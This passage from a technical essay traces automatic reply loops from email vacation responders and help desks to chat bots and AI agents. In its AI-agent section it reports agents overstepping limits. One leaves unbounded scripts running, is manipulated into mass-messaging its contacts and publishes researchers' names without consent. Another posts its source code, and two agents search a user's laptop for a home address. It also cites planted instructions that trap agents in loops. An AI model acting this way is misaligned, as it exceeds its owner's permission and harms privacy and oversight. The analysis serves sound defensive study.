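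A sample configuration from Dovecot lets users set a period as short as one hour. Suppose Ben's responder uses that period, while Ana's answers every message immediately. Ben and Ana are both away for a week, or 168 hours. The table shows how many replies Ben's responder sends, depending on how long Ana's answer takes to come back.

| Time until Ana's answer arrives | Ben's responder drops early replies | Ben's responder postpones early replies |
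|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 168 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 168 |
| 2 hours | 84 | 84 |
| 8 hours | 21 | 21 |

In the first row, Ana's answer comes back after ten seconds. If Ben's responder drops its reply to that answer, Ana's responder has nothing to answer and the exchange ends. No reply goes out at 10:00, because no message arrives then to trigger one. If Ben's responder instead postpones the reply until 10:00, Ana's responder answers it at once, Ben's sends its next reply at 11:00, and the loop continues indefinitely at this slower pace.

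The last two rows show that dropping replies can also fail. When Ana's answer takes two hours, the one-hour period has already passed, so Ben's responder sends her another notice and the limit has no effect on the loop. The period therefore has to be longer than the time a message and its answer take.

This is a good reason for a period of several days. Most mail arrives within seconds, but under Klensin's rules a server may keep trying to deliver a message for four or five days. A seven-day period covers one such delay. Two in a row could exceed it, but a loop that takes ten days per round is not urgent.

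Very short periods between replies let a loop produce more messages. The vacation manual in OSDyson, another Unix system, has an example setting that lets the program answer the same sender every minute. If Ana's answers took 90 seconds to arrive, a responder with that setting would send her 6,720 notices in a week.

Some responders allow several replies per period, such as SureSupport's five in three hours. Let *k* be the number of replies allowed, *T* the period, and *d* the time between one reply and the answer to it. If the period starts with the first message, the responder has used up its allowance by the time message *k* + 1 arrives, which is *kd* after the first. It drops the next reply if

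kd < T, or d < T/k.

With a limit of five replies in three hours, *T*/*k* is 36 minutes, so a loop with a ten-second round trip ends after five replies from this side, but one with a 40-minute round trip never reaches the limit. A limit of five replies a day would stop any loop with a round trip shorter than 4 hours 48 minutes, and someone who wrote five times in quick succession would still get five answers.

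### Full records and changing addresses

A responder can't store every address forever. Showalter and Freed allow servers to limit the record to as few as 1,000 replies and recommend discarding the oldest first. Losing an old entry rarely matters, because the chain with that sender has usually ended and the sender would have to write again to start another.

According to Microsoft, Exchange Online instead stops adding senders when its record reaches 10,000. Senders already in the record still get no second reply, but anyone else gets a reply to every message. A busy mailbox whose automatic reply stays on for years could therefore lose its protection against new senders. Exchange's notices also have an empty return path, so a loop would still need a program that replied to an address other than the return path.

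The record also fails if the other program keeps changing its address. Suppose a help desk sends each acknowledgement from a new address that contains the ticket number, such as ticket-1441@example.org. That address isn't in Ana's record, so her vacation program replies. The help desk then opens ticket 1442 and sends an acknowledgement from another new address, so the loop continues. The help desk could stop the loop with its own record, because Ana's address stays the same.

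Ana's responder could record only the part of the address after the @, but then after it replied to one person at a large company, nobody else there would get a notice. It could also limit the total number of replies it sends to all senders. *Sieve Vacation Extension* (George and Leiba, 2011) allows servers to impose additional limits when users choose very short periods. A cap of 100 replies a day would limit this loop to 100 replies that day, but real people who wrote after the cap was reached would also get no notice that day.

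Nor does a record prevent backscatter. If a spammer forges Carla's address, every vacation responder that gets the spam can still answer her once.

### Tickets that create more tickets

The rule of answering each sender only once is hardest to apply to help desks. A friend who has received Ben's vacation notice doesn't need it again, but a customer who reports two faults may want an acknowledgement of each. Moore's limit of one reply in several days applies to personal and group responders, not to service responders such as help desks.

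Sieve later gained an extension for this purpose, written by George and Leiba, that lets users set the period in seconds. A period of 0 turns off the limit on repeat replies to the same sender. Their example is an automatic reply telling customers that a service representative will contact them, usually within one business day. They also warn that this setting could generate many replies. Dovecot leaves the extension off unless an administrator enables it, and recommends against setting the minimum period to zero.

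In *Autoreply Wars*, Grubb described a mail loop involving a help desk that answered everything. He ran Request Tracker, a program that turns incoming mail into tickets. Somebody wrote to it from an account whose responder announced a change of address. Request Tracker sent an acknowledgement, and the responder sent its announcement again, as "a completely new message" rather than a reply. Request Tracker acknowledged that too, and the loop continued.

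Help desk software uses several clues to match mail to an existing ticket. BoldDesk, a help desk service, looks for a ticket number in the subject, a hidden one in the body, and header fields that refer to earlier messages. If an automatic reply has none of these, the software may open a new ticket.

The forum post *Loop scenario* (2017) describes the same problem in ServiceNow, another ticket system. A customer had set up an Outlook rule that answered mail with a fixed subject and text. The answer lacked the case number, so ServiceNow opened a new case and notified the customer, and the rule answered the notification. The rule was probably the kind Microsoft calls "have server reply using a specific message". Microsoft suggests this kind to people who want to answer every message, because it doesn't use the record that limits out-of-office replies.

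Gerrit Kuilder replied that ServiceNow had a setting to ignore mail with certain headers, including "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" by default. The loop had occurred anyway, perhaps because the Outlook rule didn't add the header or somebody had changed the setting. The thread doesn't record whether the suggestion worked.

A limit of one acknowledgement per ticket would not have stopped either loop if each automatic reply opened a new ticket, because the program would have kept creating tickets and acknowledging each one once. The limit has to apply to the sender, whose address stayed the same.

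### A limit for each sender

Vivek Khera proposed such a limit in reply to Grubb. He had dealt with such loops while running various services and thought the only way to block them was to keep a record of addresses. Under his proposal, Request Tracker would keep a list for each queue (a category of tickets, such as billing or repairs) and acknowledge each address at most once in about 30 minutes. Another participant pointed out that a contributed add-on for Request Tracker already did much the same.

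With this limit, Ana's exchange with the help desk is short. She writes about her bill at 9:00. The help desk opens a ticket and sends an acknowledgement, which her vacation responder answers. The help desk opens a second ticket but doesn't send another acknowledgement, so her responder has nothing more to answer. The staff get two tickets instead of 1,440 a day.

Thirty minutes is short enough that a customer who writes again in the afternoon gets another acknowledgement. But if Ana's notices took 40 minutes to come back, each would arrive after the limit expired, and the staff would get 36 tickets a day. A limit of a few acknowledgements per day would also stop that loop, and a customer who reported three faults in ten minutes could get an acknowledgement for each.

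The limit should apply to acknowledgements, not tickets. If Ana writes about a stolen card ten minutes after her message about the bill, the staff need to see both messages, even if she gets only one acknowledgement. Discarding the second message to prevent a loop would do more damage than opening an extra ticket.

### When silence does harm

A missing reply can cause problems even if the staff see every message. *I need a way to send automatic replies to the same sender* (2024) describes an Outlook user who wanted to send customers an appointment-booking link whenever they wrote in. Both Outlook's out-of-office feature and a rule the user had set up answered each customer only once, so a returning customer would get no link for the next appointment.

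Sender suppression can also leave people who have never written before without a reply. Tiger Technologies' *How do I send an automatic reply* describes this problem with website contact forms that send every message from the same address. A responder receiving these messages sends no more than one reply a week, however many people use the form.

Answering each sender only once can also cause problems for ticket systems. SAP's *OOO Auto-Reply Triggered Only Once for Tickets* describes users of a customer service program who expected an out-of-office reply for every ticket they wrote about. Outlook sent only the first, because all the messages came from the same sender. If two employees handled two tickets for the same absent customer, the second might wait for an answer without knowing that the customer was away. SAP describes the behaviour as a limitation of Outlook and Exchange that prevents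 loops.

Recording the type of reply, as Sieve does, avoids some of this harm. A help desk could send Ana one acknowledgement for her bill and another, with different instructions, for her stolen card. It would still send each type only once in a given period, so a loop could produce no more replies in that period than there were types. But this doesn't help people who share an address. For a web form, the site's own program can send the confirmation to the address the visitor typed in, though it then needs protection against forged requests.

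### Holding suspected loops for a person

A help desk can also hold a suspicious message for staff to review. BoldDesk checks incoming mail for headers such as Auto-Submitted and Precedence, and for repetition that suggests two programs are answering each other. If it finds signs of a loop, it puts the message in a list called Suspended Emails instead of adding it to a ticket. Staff can recover the message if it is genuine.

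Suspending the message ends the chain just as dropping a reply does, provided that nothing releases the message automatically. Ana's vacation notice would wait in the list, and the help desk would send no acknowledgement, so her responder would send nothing. If the software released suspended messages after an hour without human review and acknowledged them as usual, it would only delay the loop.

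Holding a message also reduces the harm of a wrong guess. A customer whose complaint looks like an automatic reply loses some time, but somebody can still answer it. This depends on staff checking the list, because a customer whose complaint sits there for a month has in effect received no service. BoldDesk doesn't publish how many repetitions trigger a suspension or what share of suspended messages turn out to be genuine, so it is hard to judge how much work the list creates.

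The list can grow even without a loop when two help desks exchange mail. Some help desks send a new notification for every update to a ticket, whether or not anyone has answered the last one. Suppressing acknowledgements doesn't stop those notifications, because they aren't replies. BoldDesk says that email can't keep two ticket systems reliably synchronized, and recommends connecting them directly through software that matches the ticket numbers and filters out duplicate updates. BoldDesk automatically suspends messages between two support addresses in the same BoldDesk account.

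## Messages that bots must not answer in chat systems

Moore wrote RFC 3834 for internet email and did not consider how its recommendations would work in instant messaging, text messages or Usenet newsgroups. Reply loops also happen in chat systems, and the designers of one such system had published a rule against them 11 years before RFC 3834.

A chat bot is a program that uses a chat account. A bot that answers messages is a responder, and two such bots can form a reply loop, as two vacation programs can. The loop is fast because chat messages usually arrive within about a second. Many bots also work in shared rooms, where every message reaches everybody, as on a mailing list.

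### The IRC rule

Internet Relay Chat (IRC) has one command for ordinary messages, PRIVMSG, and another called NOTICE. Both send text to a person or to a channel (a shared room). The difference, according to *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993), is that "automatic replies must never be sent in response to a NOTICE message".

The original Internet Relay Chat rule against automatic replies to NOTICE messages was meant to prevent loops between programs that respond automatically to what they receive. NOTICE was expected to be used mostly by "automatons", meaning clients with "either an AI or other interactive program controlling their actions". Kalt (2000), in *Internet Relay Chat*, kept the rule and put "MUST NEVER" in capitals, which is stronger than Moore's "SHOULD NOT" for replies to email marked as automatic, although Kalt's document has only informational status.

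Suppose Ben runs a help bot on IRC, and Ana has a script that tells people she is busy.

1. Ana sends Ben's bot a question as a PRIVMSG.
2. Ben's bot answers with a NOTICE.
3. Ana's script sees that the answer is a NOTICE and sends nothing.

If Ben's bot wrongly answered with a PRIVMSG, Ana's script would reply with a NOTICE, which Ben's bot must not answer. Like the Auto-Submitted header, NOTICE doesn't protect Ben's bot from a script that answers everything with a PRIVMSG.

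The rule against automatically answering a NOTICE applies to servers too. If a bot sends a NOTICE to somebody who has just disconnected, the server must not return an error. Email has a similar rule against bouncing a bounce. Both rules have the drawback that the sender never learns that the message failed.

Some client software applies the rule for its users. EPIC, an IRC client, automatically turns a message sent in response to a PRIVMSG into a NOTICE. If a user's script tries to answer a NOTICE, EPIC displays an error and doesn't send the message, according to its help page for the command. A script's author can therefore forget the rule without causing a loop.

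### Away messages on IRC

IRC also has a version of the vacation notice. A user can set an away message, such as "Gone to lunch", and the server sends it to anyone who writes to that user directly.

Two away messages can't trigger each other. If Ana writes to Ben while both are away, her server sends her Ben's away message as a numbered server reply, 301, instead of a PRIVMSG. Only a PRIVMSG triggers an away message, so the server doesn't send Ana's. A loop would need a script that responded to reply 301 by writing to Ben again.

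Messages to a channel don't trigger away messages. If Carla asks a question in a channel where five members are away, she gets no automatic replies, whereas on a badly protected mailing list she might start a flood of them. But the specification doesn't limit repeats, so if Ana writes to Ben ten times while he is away, she gets his away message ten times.

### Matrix's m.notice

Matrix, a newer chat system, gives each message a type, such as m.text for ordinary text or m.image for a picture. Bots are supposed to use m.notice for their responses. Matrix's *Client-Server API* specifies that these messages "must never be automatically responded to", to help prevent two automated clients from exchanging messages forever. It also recommends that chat programs display them differently from ordinary text, so that people can recognise them.

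The rule was milder in an early definition, *NoticeMessage*, under which bots only "ought to ignore" such messages. The later wording is stricter about replies but lets a bot read a notice and act on it, much as a help desk may file a marked email without answering it.

A Matrix message has only one type, so a bot can't send a picture that is both m.image and m.notice. Two bots that answer pictures with pictures could therefore form a loop, with no way to mark their pictures as notices. Matrix proposal 3955 would replace m.notice with a marker that works for more than text.

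### A bot that answers itself

The simplest chat loop needs only one bot. Suppose a gardening club's channel has a bot that replies to any message containing the word "frost".

1. Carla writes, "Will there be frost tonight?"
2. The bot finds the word and posts, "No frost expected tonight."
3. The server delivers the bot's message to everybody in the channel, including the bot.
4. The bot finds "frost" in its own message and posts the forecast again.

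Each message sets off one more, so the gain is 1. A Real Python programming tutorial demonstrates this failure with a birthday bot on the chat service Discord. The bot pauses now and then, perhaps because of Discord's rate limits, but keeps posting until the programmer stops it.

To prevent this, a bot should check who wrote a message before doing anything else. In an example from Pycord's *Event Reference*, the manual for a library used to build Discord bots, the program stops if the bot itself wrote the message. Otherwise, it checks whether the message starts with "$hello". With the same author check, the gardening bot would stop at step 4.

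Pycord's example wouldn't loop even without the check, because its reply, "Hello World!", doesn't start with "$hello". But without the check, it would loop if a programmer later changed the trigger to any message containing "hello", regardless of case.

A change of settings can make a bot start receiving its own messages. Eggdrop, a bot for IRC, normally doesn't see what it has posted. If its owner turns on a feature called echo-message, the server sends the bot copies of its own messages, and Eggdrop's *IRCv3 support* warns that these can trigger its scripts. A script that was safe before could then start answering itself.

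Matrix also returns each message to the program that sent it. The program can recognise the copy by its message ID, but the copy sometimes arrives before the server has sent the program that ID. A bot that relied on message IDs alone might then answer its own message. It can avoid this by checking the sender's account, or by checking for the transaction ID it chose when it sent the message.

The account check is too broad if a person and a program share an account. Suppose Ana's assistant program posts from her account and also takes instructions that she types there. If it ignored everything from that account, it would ignore Ana. Matrix has a similar problem with voice calls because users can call themselves. Each client creates a separate ID for the call and uses it to recognise its own messages. Ana's program would also need a way to recognise its own messages, such as a record of the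 transaction IDs it has used.

Bots built on language models need these checks too. In the forum thread *Replies to ITSELF*, a user's bot sent a page's incoming messages to Google's Gemini model and ended up answering its own replies. One participant recommended filtering out messages with the page's own sender ID, and suggested also storing the ID of the last message the bot handled. Storing that ID wouldn't stop the loop by itself, because each reply has a new ID, but it would keep the bot from handling the same message twice.

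Telling the model not to loop is a weaker protection than filtering by the sender's account, which can discard a message before the model sees it. The post *my slack bot is stuck in a reply loop repeating up to 20 times per minute* describes an AI assistant on Slack, a workplace chat service, that looped even though the user had instructed it never to loop its replies and to respond only to new messages from users. The post doesn't establish the cause. But such an instruction works only if the model can tell which messages are new and who wrote them, and at least one AI agent has mistaken its own messages for another's.

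### Labels on bot accounts

A bot that ignores its own messages can't get into a reply loop with itself, but it can still get into one with other bots. The table shows the gain in a channel where every bot receives all messages, including its own, and replies to each one it doesn't ignore.

| Bots in the channel | No check | Each ignores its own messages | Each ignores all bots |
|---|---|---|---|
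| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

To ignore all bots, a program needs a way to identify their accounts. On Discord, the data for each account can include a field named "bot", which shows whether the account belongs to an application. A bot can check this field for the author of each message and not reply if it is true. Pycord's example checks only whether a message came from its own account, so two bots written that way could still answer each other if each one's replies contained the other's trigger.

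IRC has a label for accounts as well as a marker for messages. *Bot Mode* (Oaks, 2021) specifies a way for a bot to mark itself as a bot after it connects. The server should then add a "bot" tag to every message the bot sends, though only users whose software has asked for such tags will receive them. Several IRC servers already had such labels, but they used conflicting codes. The group that maintains the newer IRC specifications ratified the common version in April 2022, according to IRCv3's *2022 Spec round-up* (2022).

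| Label | Who sets it | What it covers | Rule about automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRC's NOTICE | the sender | one message | forbidden |
| Matrix's m.notice | the sender | one text message | forbidden |
| IRC's bot mode | the bot | everything the bot sends | none |
| Discord's "bot" field | Discord | everything the account sends | none |

Discord's label has an advantage over the Auto-Submitted header and the two message types, because the other bot's programmer doesn't have to add it. Suppose Ana's bot marks nothing and answers everything, while Ben's bot ignores accounts with the label. If both have ordinary Discord bot accounts, Ben's bot can recognise Ana's and stay silent. On IRC, Ana's bot might not have marked itself as a bot, and Ben's would then treat its messages as a person's.

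An account label can still be misleading about who wrote a message. If a staff member types an announcement and posts it through a bot's account, other bots will treat it as automatic. If a program posts from a person's account, other bots will treat its messages as that person's.

### When one bot should answer another

A bot that ignores every other bot also blocks exchanges that people want. Suppose a software company has one bot that reports failed tests and another that looks up which engineer is on duty. When the first posts "Test 14 failed", the second should reply with the engineer's name. It won't do so if it ignores all accounts labelled as bots.

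Message types let one bot get a useful reply from another without starting a loop. The first bot sends its report as an ordinary message because the report needs an answer, and the second replies with a notice. The first bot must not answer the notice, so the exchange ends there.

The company could get much the same result with account labels if the second bot made an exception for the first. But the two bots could then form a loop if the first ever started answering the second. The second bot should therefore accept only test reports from the first, or the first should ignore the second's replies.

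Longer exchanges are harder to protect from loops. Suppose two scheduling bots need four messages to agree on a meeting time. Only the last can be a notice, because the bots have to answer the other three. If they never agree, neither sends the notice, and they may keep proposing times indefinitely. Palme's "loopstep" would have counted the replies in email, but neither kind of label does this, so the bots need a separate limit on reply depth.

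### What the servers enforce

Chat servers rely on bots to follow most of these rules. Under the Matrix specification, servers should reject a message that has no type or no text, but they don't have to check whether a bot has sent its message as an m.notice or has replied to one. This would be hard to check from the message alone, because people are allowed to reply to notices and an ordinary text message doesn't show whether a person typed it.

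An IRC server can combine the two kinds of label by making labelled bots use notices. InspIRCd's *The "botmode" Module (v4)* describes an option that does this in InspIRCd, a widely used IRC server program. Other bots must then not answer any message from a labelled bot. This would also prevent the test bot from getting an answer when it asks who is on duty, at least if the other bot follows the IRC rule. The option is off by default, and it affects only bots that have marked themselves. InspIRCd can also let a channel ban labelled bots, but a bot without the label would escape that too.

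Rate limits apply whether or not a bot cooperates. Discord's *Rate Limits* allows each bot up to 50 requests a second in total, with separate limits on particular operations. These separate limits often apply to each channel individually, so a bot that has reached its limit in one channel may still be able to post in another. A request over the limit fails, and Discord tells the bot how many seconds to wait before trying again.

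Delaying a bot's replies slows a loop but doesn't stop it. If a channel allowed one message a second from each bot, the gardening bot could still post its forecast 86,400 times a day. The limit would help more in a channel with three bots and a gain of 2, where it would hold the total to three messages a second instead of letting the number of messages double every round.

Discord has a harsher penalty for programs that ignore its errors. It temporarily blocks any internet address that makes 10,000 invalid requests in ten minutes. Most requests over a rate limit count as invalid, so a bot that kept trying and had 20 requests refused every second would be blocked after 8 minutes and 20 seconds. A bot that waited as instructed wouldn't reach the threshold, so the penalty can stop a badly written bot but not a loop between two bots that obey the rate limit.

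A loop can also be too slow to reach any of these limits. The Slack assistant posted up to 20 times a minute, which would be less than 1% of the 3,000 requests a minute that Discord allows each bot.

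## Reply loops observed among AI agents

The gardening bot posts its forecast because a programmer wrote a rule about the word "frost". In an AI agent, a language model determines what to send and to whom, so nobody can work out the agent's gain just by reading its code. The best way to find the gain is to watch agents in use.

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) ran six agents on a Discord server for two weeks in February 2026. Twenty researchers made requests of the agents, some ordinary and some meant to make them fail. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat apps and other tools and keeps a memory between sessions. They had email accounts, 20 GB of disk space and full use of a command line. They could also set up cron jobs, which are commands that run automatically at set times. They didn't need anyone's approval for individual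 actions.

Four of the agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The tests of looping involved only Ash and Flux, which had the same owner and both ran on Kimi K2.5, so the results are limited to two copies of one model in one set-up.

### A loop that a person was driving

An incident on the server inspired the tests. Some agents, including Flux, were writing back and forth, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to get the agents to write more. *Agents of Chaos* calls the owner's response an overreaction.

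This may not have been a reply loop. Each time the person wrote, the reply depth went back to zero. If the agents sent four messages on average after each prompt and then fell silent, the formula S = 1/(1 − g) gives a gain of 0.75, which means each chain was dying out and the person kept starting new ones. But the account doesn't establish that the agents fell silent each time. The person may have interrupted chains that would have continued.

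An owner who sees messages piling up in a channel can't easily tell these two cases apart. An alarm based on messages per hour would have gone off in both. One based on reply depth would probably not have gone off here, since the agents never sent more than a few messages in a row.

### Four attempts to start a loop

The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose. Each attempt began with a request on Discord from somebody who didn't own the agents.

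| Attempt | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash should check its files until nothing has changed | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| 2 | Ash should write the time of each check into a file, and watch whether the file goes out of date | Ash started two scripts that had no stopping condition |
| 3 | Ash should compare notes with Flux on their recent projects | The conversation ended after about six minutes |
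| 4 | Ash and Flux should answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question | The exchange lasted about an hour |

The first two attempts involved no messages between agents. In the first, Ash found one file that had changed, checked again at growing intervals, and reported that the files were stable. The second was harder because every check altered the file Ash was supposed to watch. Ash handed the work to two background scripts and announced that setup was complete.

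The scripts kept running after the conversation ended. When the user asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly answered that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later. It still left them running and offered to build a larger version. So an agent can stop writing messages and still leave work running on its owner's machine.

In the third attempt, Flux's Discord messages came back to it labelled with its own user ID, and it mistook them for messages from a second Flux. It wrote that it was "the same agent in two session contexts", or a copy made from the same files, and began posting its source code in public to compare with that of the supposed second agent. Ash described the mistake accurately but did nothing about it. Flux eventually sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation without help.

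A bot that discards messages from its own account would not have had this problem. Flux had the information it needed in a correct label, but it relied on the model to interpret that label.

The fourth attempt comes closest to the loop between Ana and Ben. The instruction to answer every message set the gain at 1, and the instruction to add a question ensured there was always something to answer. A researcher started the exchange by asking how agents might coordinate. Ash and Flux then designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions. Flux also created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

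### Nine days or one hour

*Agents of Chaos* first reported that this relay lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its later web version corrects this, reporting that the agents exchanged messages for about one hour on 8 February and then stopped their own cron jobs. That version no longer gives a token count.

The shorter figure has better support. The web version links to the Discord log and to Ash's session from that day, so readers can check the figure. Chris Wendler, one of the researchers, built the site with the AI coding program Claude Code, and the team planned to have the program compare the case studies with the logs. Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions* collects corrections proposed from such checks and has a category for claims that the logs contradict.

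The original figures also look odd together, because 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, very little for two agents instructed to answer every message. The study ended on 17 February, nine days after the relay started, so the first version may have mistakenly given the time until the study ended instead of the time until the last message.

In the first version, the agents continued the relay until somebody intervened, whereas in the corrected version they ended it themselves. Two vacation responders with no loop protection would never do that. But this was a single trial, and the request included no stopping point. We can't tell whether agents usually stop after an hour or whether these two happened to.

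A researcher started the relay by telling both agents to keep answering each other. The case shows that an outsider can start such a loop and make the owner pay for it, but not how often agents would fall into one in ordinary work.

### An agent that couldn't stop replying

Another case in the study shows how hard it can be for an agent to stay silent. Ash had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained on Discord, rejected each remedy Ash offered, and eventually demanded that it leave the server. Ash agreed, although only an administrator could remove it.

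Ash then announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again each time somebody new wrote to it. *Agents of Chaos* attributes this to Ash having no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. On that view, even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed to stop unless its software let it opt out of responding.

This was mostly an argument between an agent and people, not a reply loop. But the same fault could sustain a loop, because an announcement that an agent has finished is still a message, and another agent may answer it. If two agents each acknowledged the other's goodbye, every message would produce one reply, a gain of 1. Discourse's forum had a similar fault when it sent notices explaining that it didn't accept automatic mail. The study doesn't report two agents trading goodbyes, so this loop remains a possibility for AI agents.

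### Mail agents that answer themselves

Developers have also reported accidental loops, though with much less evidence. In *Gmail*, a post on the forum of the automation tool n8n, a user called jemma12 described an agent that answered customers' emails. The workflow started whenever a new message appeared in the Gmail account. The agent's own replies counted as new messages, so the agent answered those too.

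Another participant suggested a filter that would ignore mail from the agent's own address, and jemma12 reported that it "worked perfectly". The agent then began sending two emails when it should have sent one, and the thread closed without an explanation. If such an agent exchanged mail with a customer's unprotected vacation responder, the number of messages would double on every round trip, as it did between Outlook and Mailman.

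One forum user's account, with no logs or message count, is weak evidence. But it fits a mechanism that Nylas, which sells software that gives programs access to email accounts, describes in its documentation. Nylas notifies an agent's program whenever a message is created, whether it is incoming or outgoing. If the program doesn't check who sent the message, the agent's own reply triggers the agent again, causing what Nylas calls a "reply storm".

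Nylas also explains how an agent can answer one message twice. The service may deliver the same notification more than once, for example if the agent's program is slow to confirm the first. Two copies of the program may also pick up the same notification at once. Nylas says such duplicates happen more often than developers expect when traffic is heavy, but it gives no figures.

Occasional duplicate replies would make a loop grow. Suppose two agents answer every message from each other, and each sends a second reply to one message in ten. The gain is then 1.1 instead of 1. After ten rounds there are about 2.6 messages per round on average, and after 50 rounds about 117.

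Limits inside the agent's software may not stop a reply loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a paper on endless loops in agent programs, describes the usual limits, such as a maximum number of turns, a time limit or a budget. It argues that a loop is dangerous when no effective limit covers the path by which the agent's output returns as input. If each incoming email starts a new run, a per-run count of turns starts again from zero, as the hop count does with each reply, so each run can finish normally while the exchange continues.

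### Sixty messages to a silent owner

In one recent report, agents wrote more because nobody answered. On 2 October 2026, an X user called Grok's Therapist, a self-described AI researcher, posted about two OpenClaw agents on their laptop. According to NDTV's *I Love You*, the user had been ill and went to bed without telling the agents. At about 11 pm, one agent messaged the other to ask whether it had heard from the user.

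Over the next six hours, the agents searched the laptop for contact details, found the user's home address and looked for ways to reach the emergency services. They also sent the user more than 60 messages. According to the post, both agents did so "independently", so the figure could be the total or the number from each. If it is the total, the user got a message about every six minutes.

The two agents' messages to each other may have formed a reply loop, but their messages to the user did not, because the user sent nothing for them to answer. Ana's vacation responder sends nothing unless mail arrives, but these agents had cron jobs or some similar means of acting without a new message, and they apparently treated the lack of an answer as a reason to write again. A rule that limits replies to each sender would not obviously apply to the messages to the user, since they weren't replies.

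The story is based on one person's post and screenshots, and NDTV says only that it "apparently" happened. It is a report of something that can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence than the relay between Ash and Flux, for which the researchers published logs.

### Loops in teams of agents

There are larger studies of agents that work together on a task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, which are programs for building such teams. Repeating a step that an agent had already completed made up 15.7% of the failures, not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%, and wandering from the task made up 7.4%.

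Shapira et al. cite this work as evidence of "circular exchanges" between agents. The phrase fairly describes some of the failures, but the percentages don't measure reply loops. An agent can repeat a step such as a search or a calculation without writing to anybody.

Repetition isn't always a fault. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the same categories to its own agents, reported that those using the model Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. An agent looking for the cause of a problem may have good reason to check something twice. A rule that stopped every agent at its first repeated step would have ended more than two thirds of those successful runs early.

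*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the teams Cemri and colleagues studied shared a coordinating program and a workspace. It argues that several of their categories, including repeated steps, depend on this shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. Separate agents can still repeat themselves, as conversations between pairs of models show. But the 15.7% figure can't be used as an estimate for mail agents, because Ana's agent and a help desk's agent at another company would share only their messages.

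No one has a good estimate to replace it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) looked only at multi-round runs that ended incorrectly, and it states that its experiments don't cover the full range of real settings. A study that selects failures can show what kinds occur but not how many conversations go wrong. To measure that, someone would have to count both the loops and the exchanges that ended normally among a known number of agents in ordinary use.

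*Agents of Chaos* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which planted instructions sent agents into endless loops of actions with a success rate above 80%. These were deliberate attacks, so the rate indicates how vulnerable those agents were to an attacker but doesn't measure how often two well-meaning owners' agents would start a loop.

### How these exchanges differ from vacation loops

Unlike Ben's vacation responder, which sends the same notice every time, Ash and Flux wrote a new message with a new question at each turn, so MIT's rule against repeated messages would not have deleted any of them.

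Sometimes the wording does stop changing. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes conversations between pairs of models that ran for up to 25 turns, with one message from each model per turn. Most stayed coherent for a while, then settled into similar sentences, with each model repeating the other's last message until the experiment ended. Fifteen conversations finished without getting stuck this way. A rule against identical messages could have caught the exact repeats, but only after several turns of ordinary-looking text.

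*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops" in a study of sales agents that wrote to a program playing a difficult customer. In these loops, the customer rejects a fluent and relevant message, and the agent tries the same approach again in different words. The two scheduling bots that never agree on a time could get into a loop like this.

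The same paper describes a kind of deadlock in which the customer won't continue until the agent clicks a link or signs a confidentiality agreement, which the agent's rules forbid. The agent declines politely, the customer asks again, and the conversation continues without progress. Both programs are following their instructions, so better-written messages from either one would not end the deadlock.

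The subject can also change during a loop. The relay began with a question and turned into a project that nobody had asked for. In the experiments with paired models, the conversation also moved far from its original subject. This makes a loop harder for an owner to recognise than a thousand identical vacation notices, because the latest messages may look like sensible work on a new task.

An agent can also change how many messages it sends, whereas a vacation responder writes to one address each time unless it is misconfigured. In another test on the same server, a researcher posing as Ash's owner persuaded it that there was an emergency, and Ash sent urgent messages to its entire contact list. If ten of those contacts had been agents that each replied, one message would have set off ten replies. The same agent can therefore have a gain below 1 in one conversation and far above 1 in the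 next, without any change to its software.

Finally, part of an exchange between agents may be useful. Nobody had wanted the protocol that Ash and Flux wrote, so it is hard to say whether it was of any use. Doug and Mira, the two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, had exchanges with clearer benefits. Doug had learned to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach Mira. The two worked out how their computers differed and adjusted the instructions over several messages until Mira could do it too. On another occasion, Doug warned Mira that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both of them, and they agreed on a more cautious policy without anyone telling them to.

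Ana loses nothing if her vacation responder ignores every automatic message, because notices from Ben's responder never need an automatic answer. But Mira would have missed both the lesson and the warning if it had ignored every message from other agents.

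## Applying the email conventions to AI agents

The rules against mail loops are based on the structure of the traffic: how many servers a message has passed through, whether a program wrote it, where a reply would go, and whether the sender has already had one. Email has no equivalent of the rapid fall in prices that can trigger a trading halt on a stock exchange, and the amount of traffic is a poor substitute because a slow loop produces less mail than a popular newsletter.

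These rules depend on five assumptions about the programs involved. All five hold fairly well for vacation responders, but some fail for AI agents.

| Premise | Vacation responders | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can recognise automatic mail | true if the sender marks it | less often true |
| Nobody needs an automatic answer to it | true | often false |
| Silence costs little | true | often false |
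| Senders keep the same address | mostly true | mostly true, but agents can get new accounts |
| One party that follows the rules can end a loop | true of sender suppression, but not of markers | true if software outside the model enforces the rule |

### Which premises still hold

A vacation notice is fairly easy to recognise even without a marker, because its wording hardly changes. An agent's message can read like a person's, so the recipient's software depends more on headers and account labels. But the headers may not reach a receiving agent. Nylas warns in a guide to detecting automatic replies that its service leaves headers out unless a program asks for them, and that some of the markers may be lost on two kinds of mail account. An agent may also share its owner's account, so a program and a person write from the same address.

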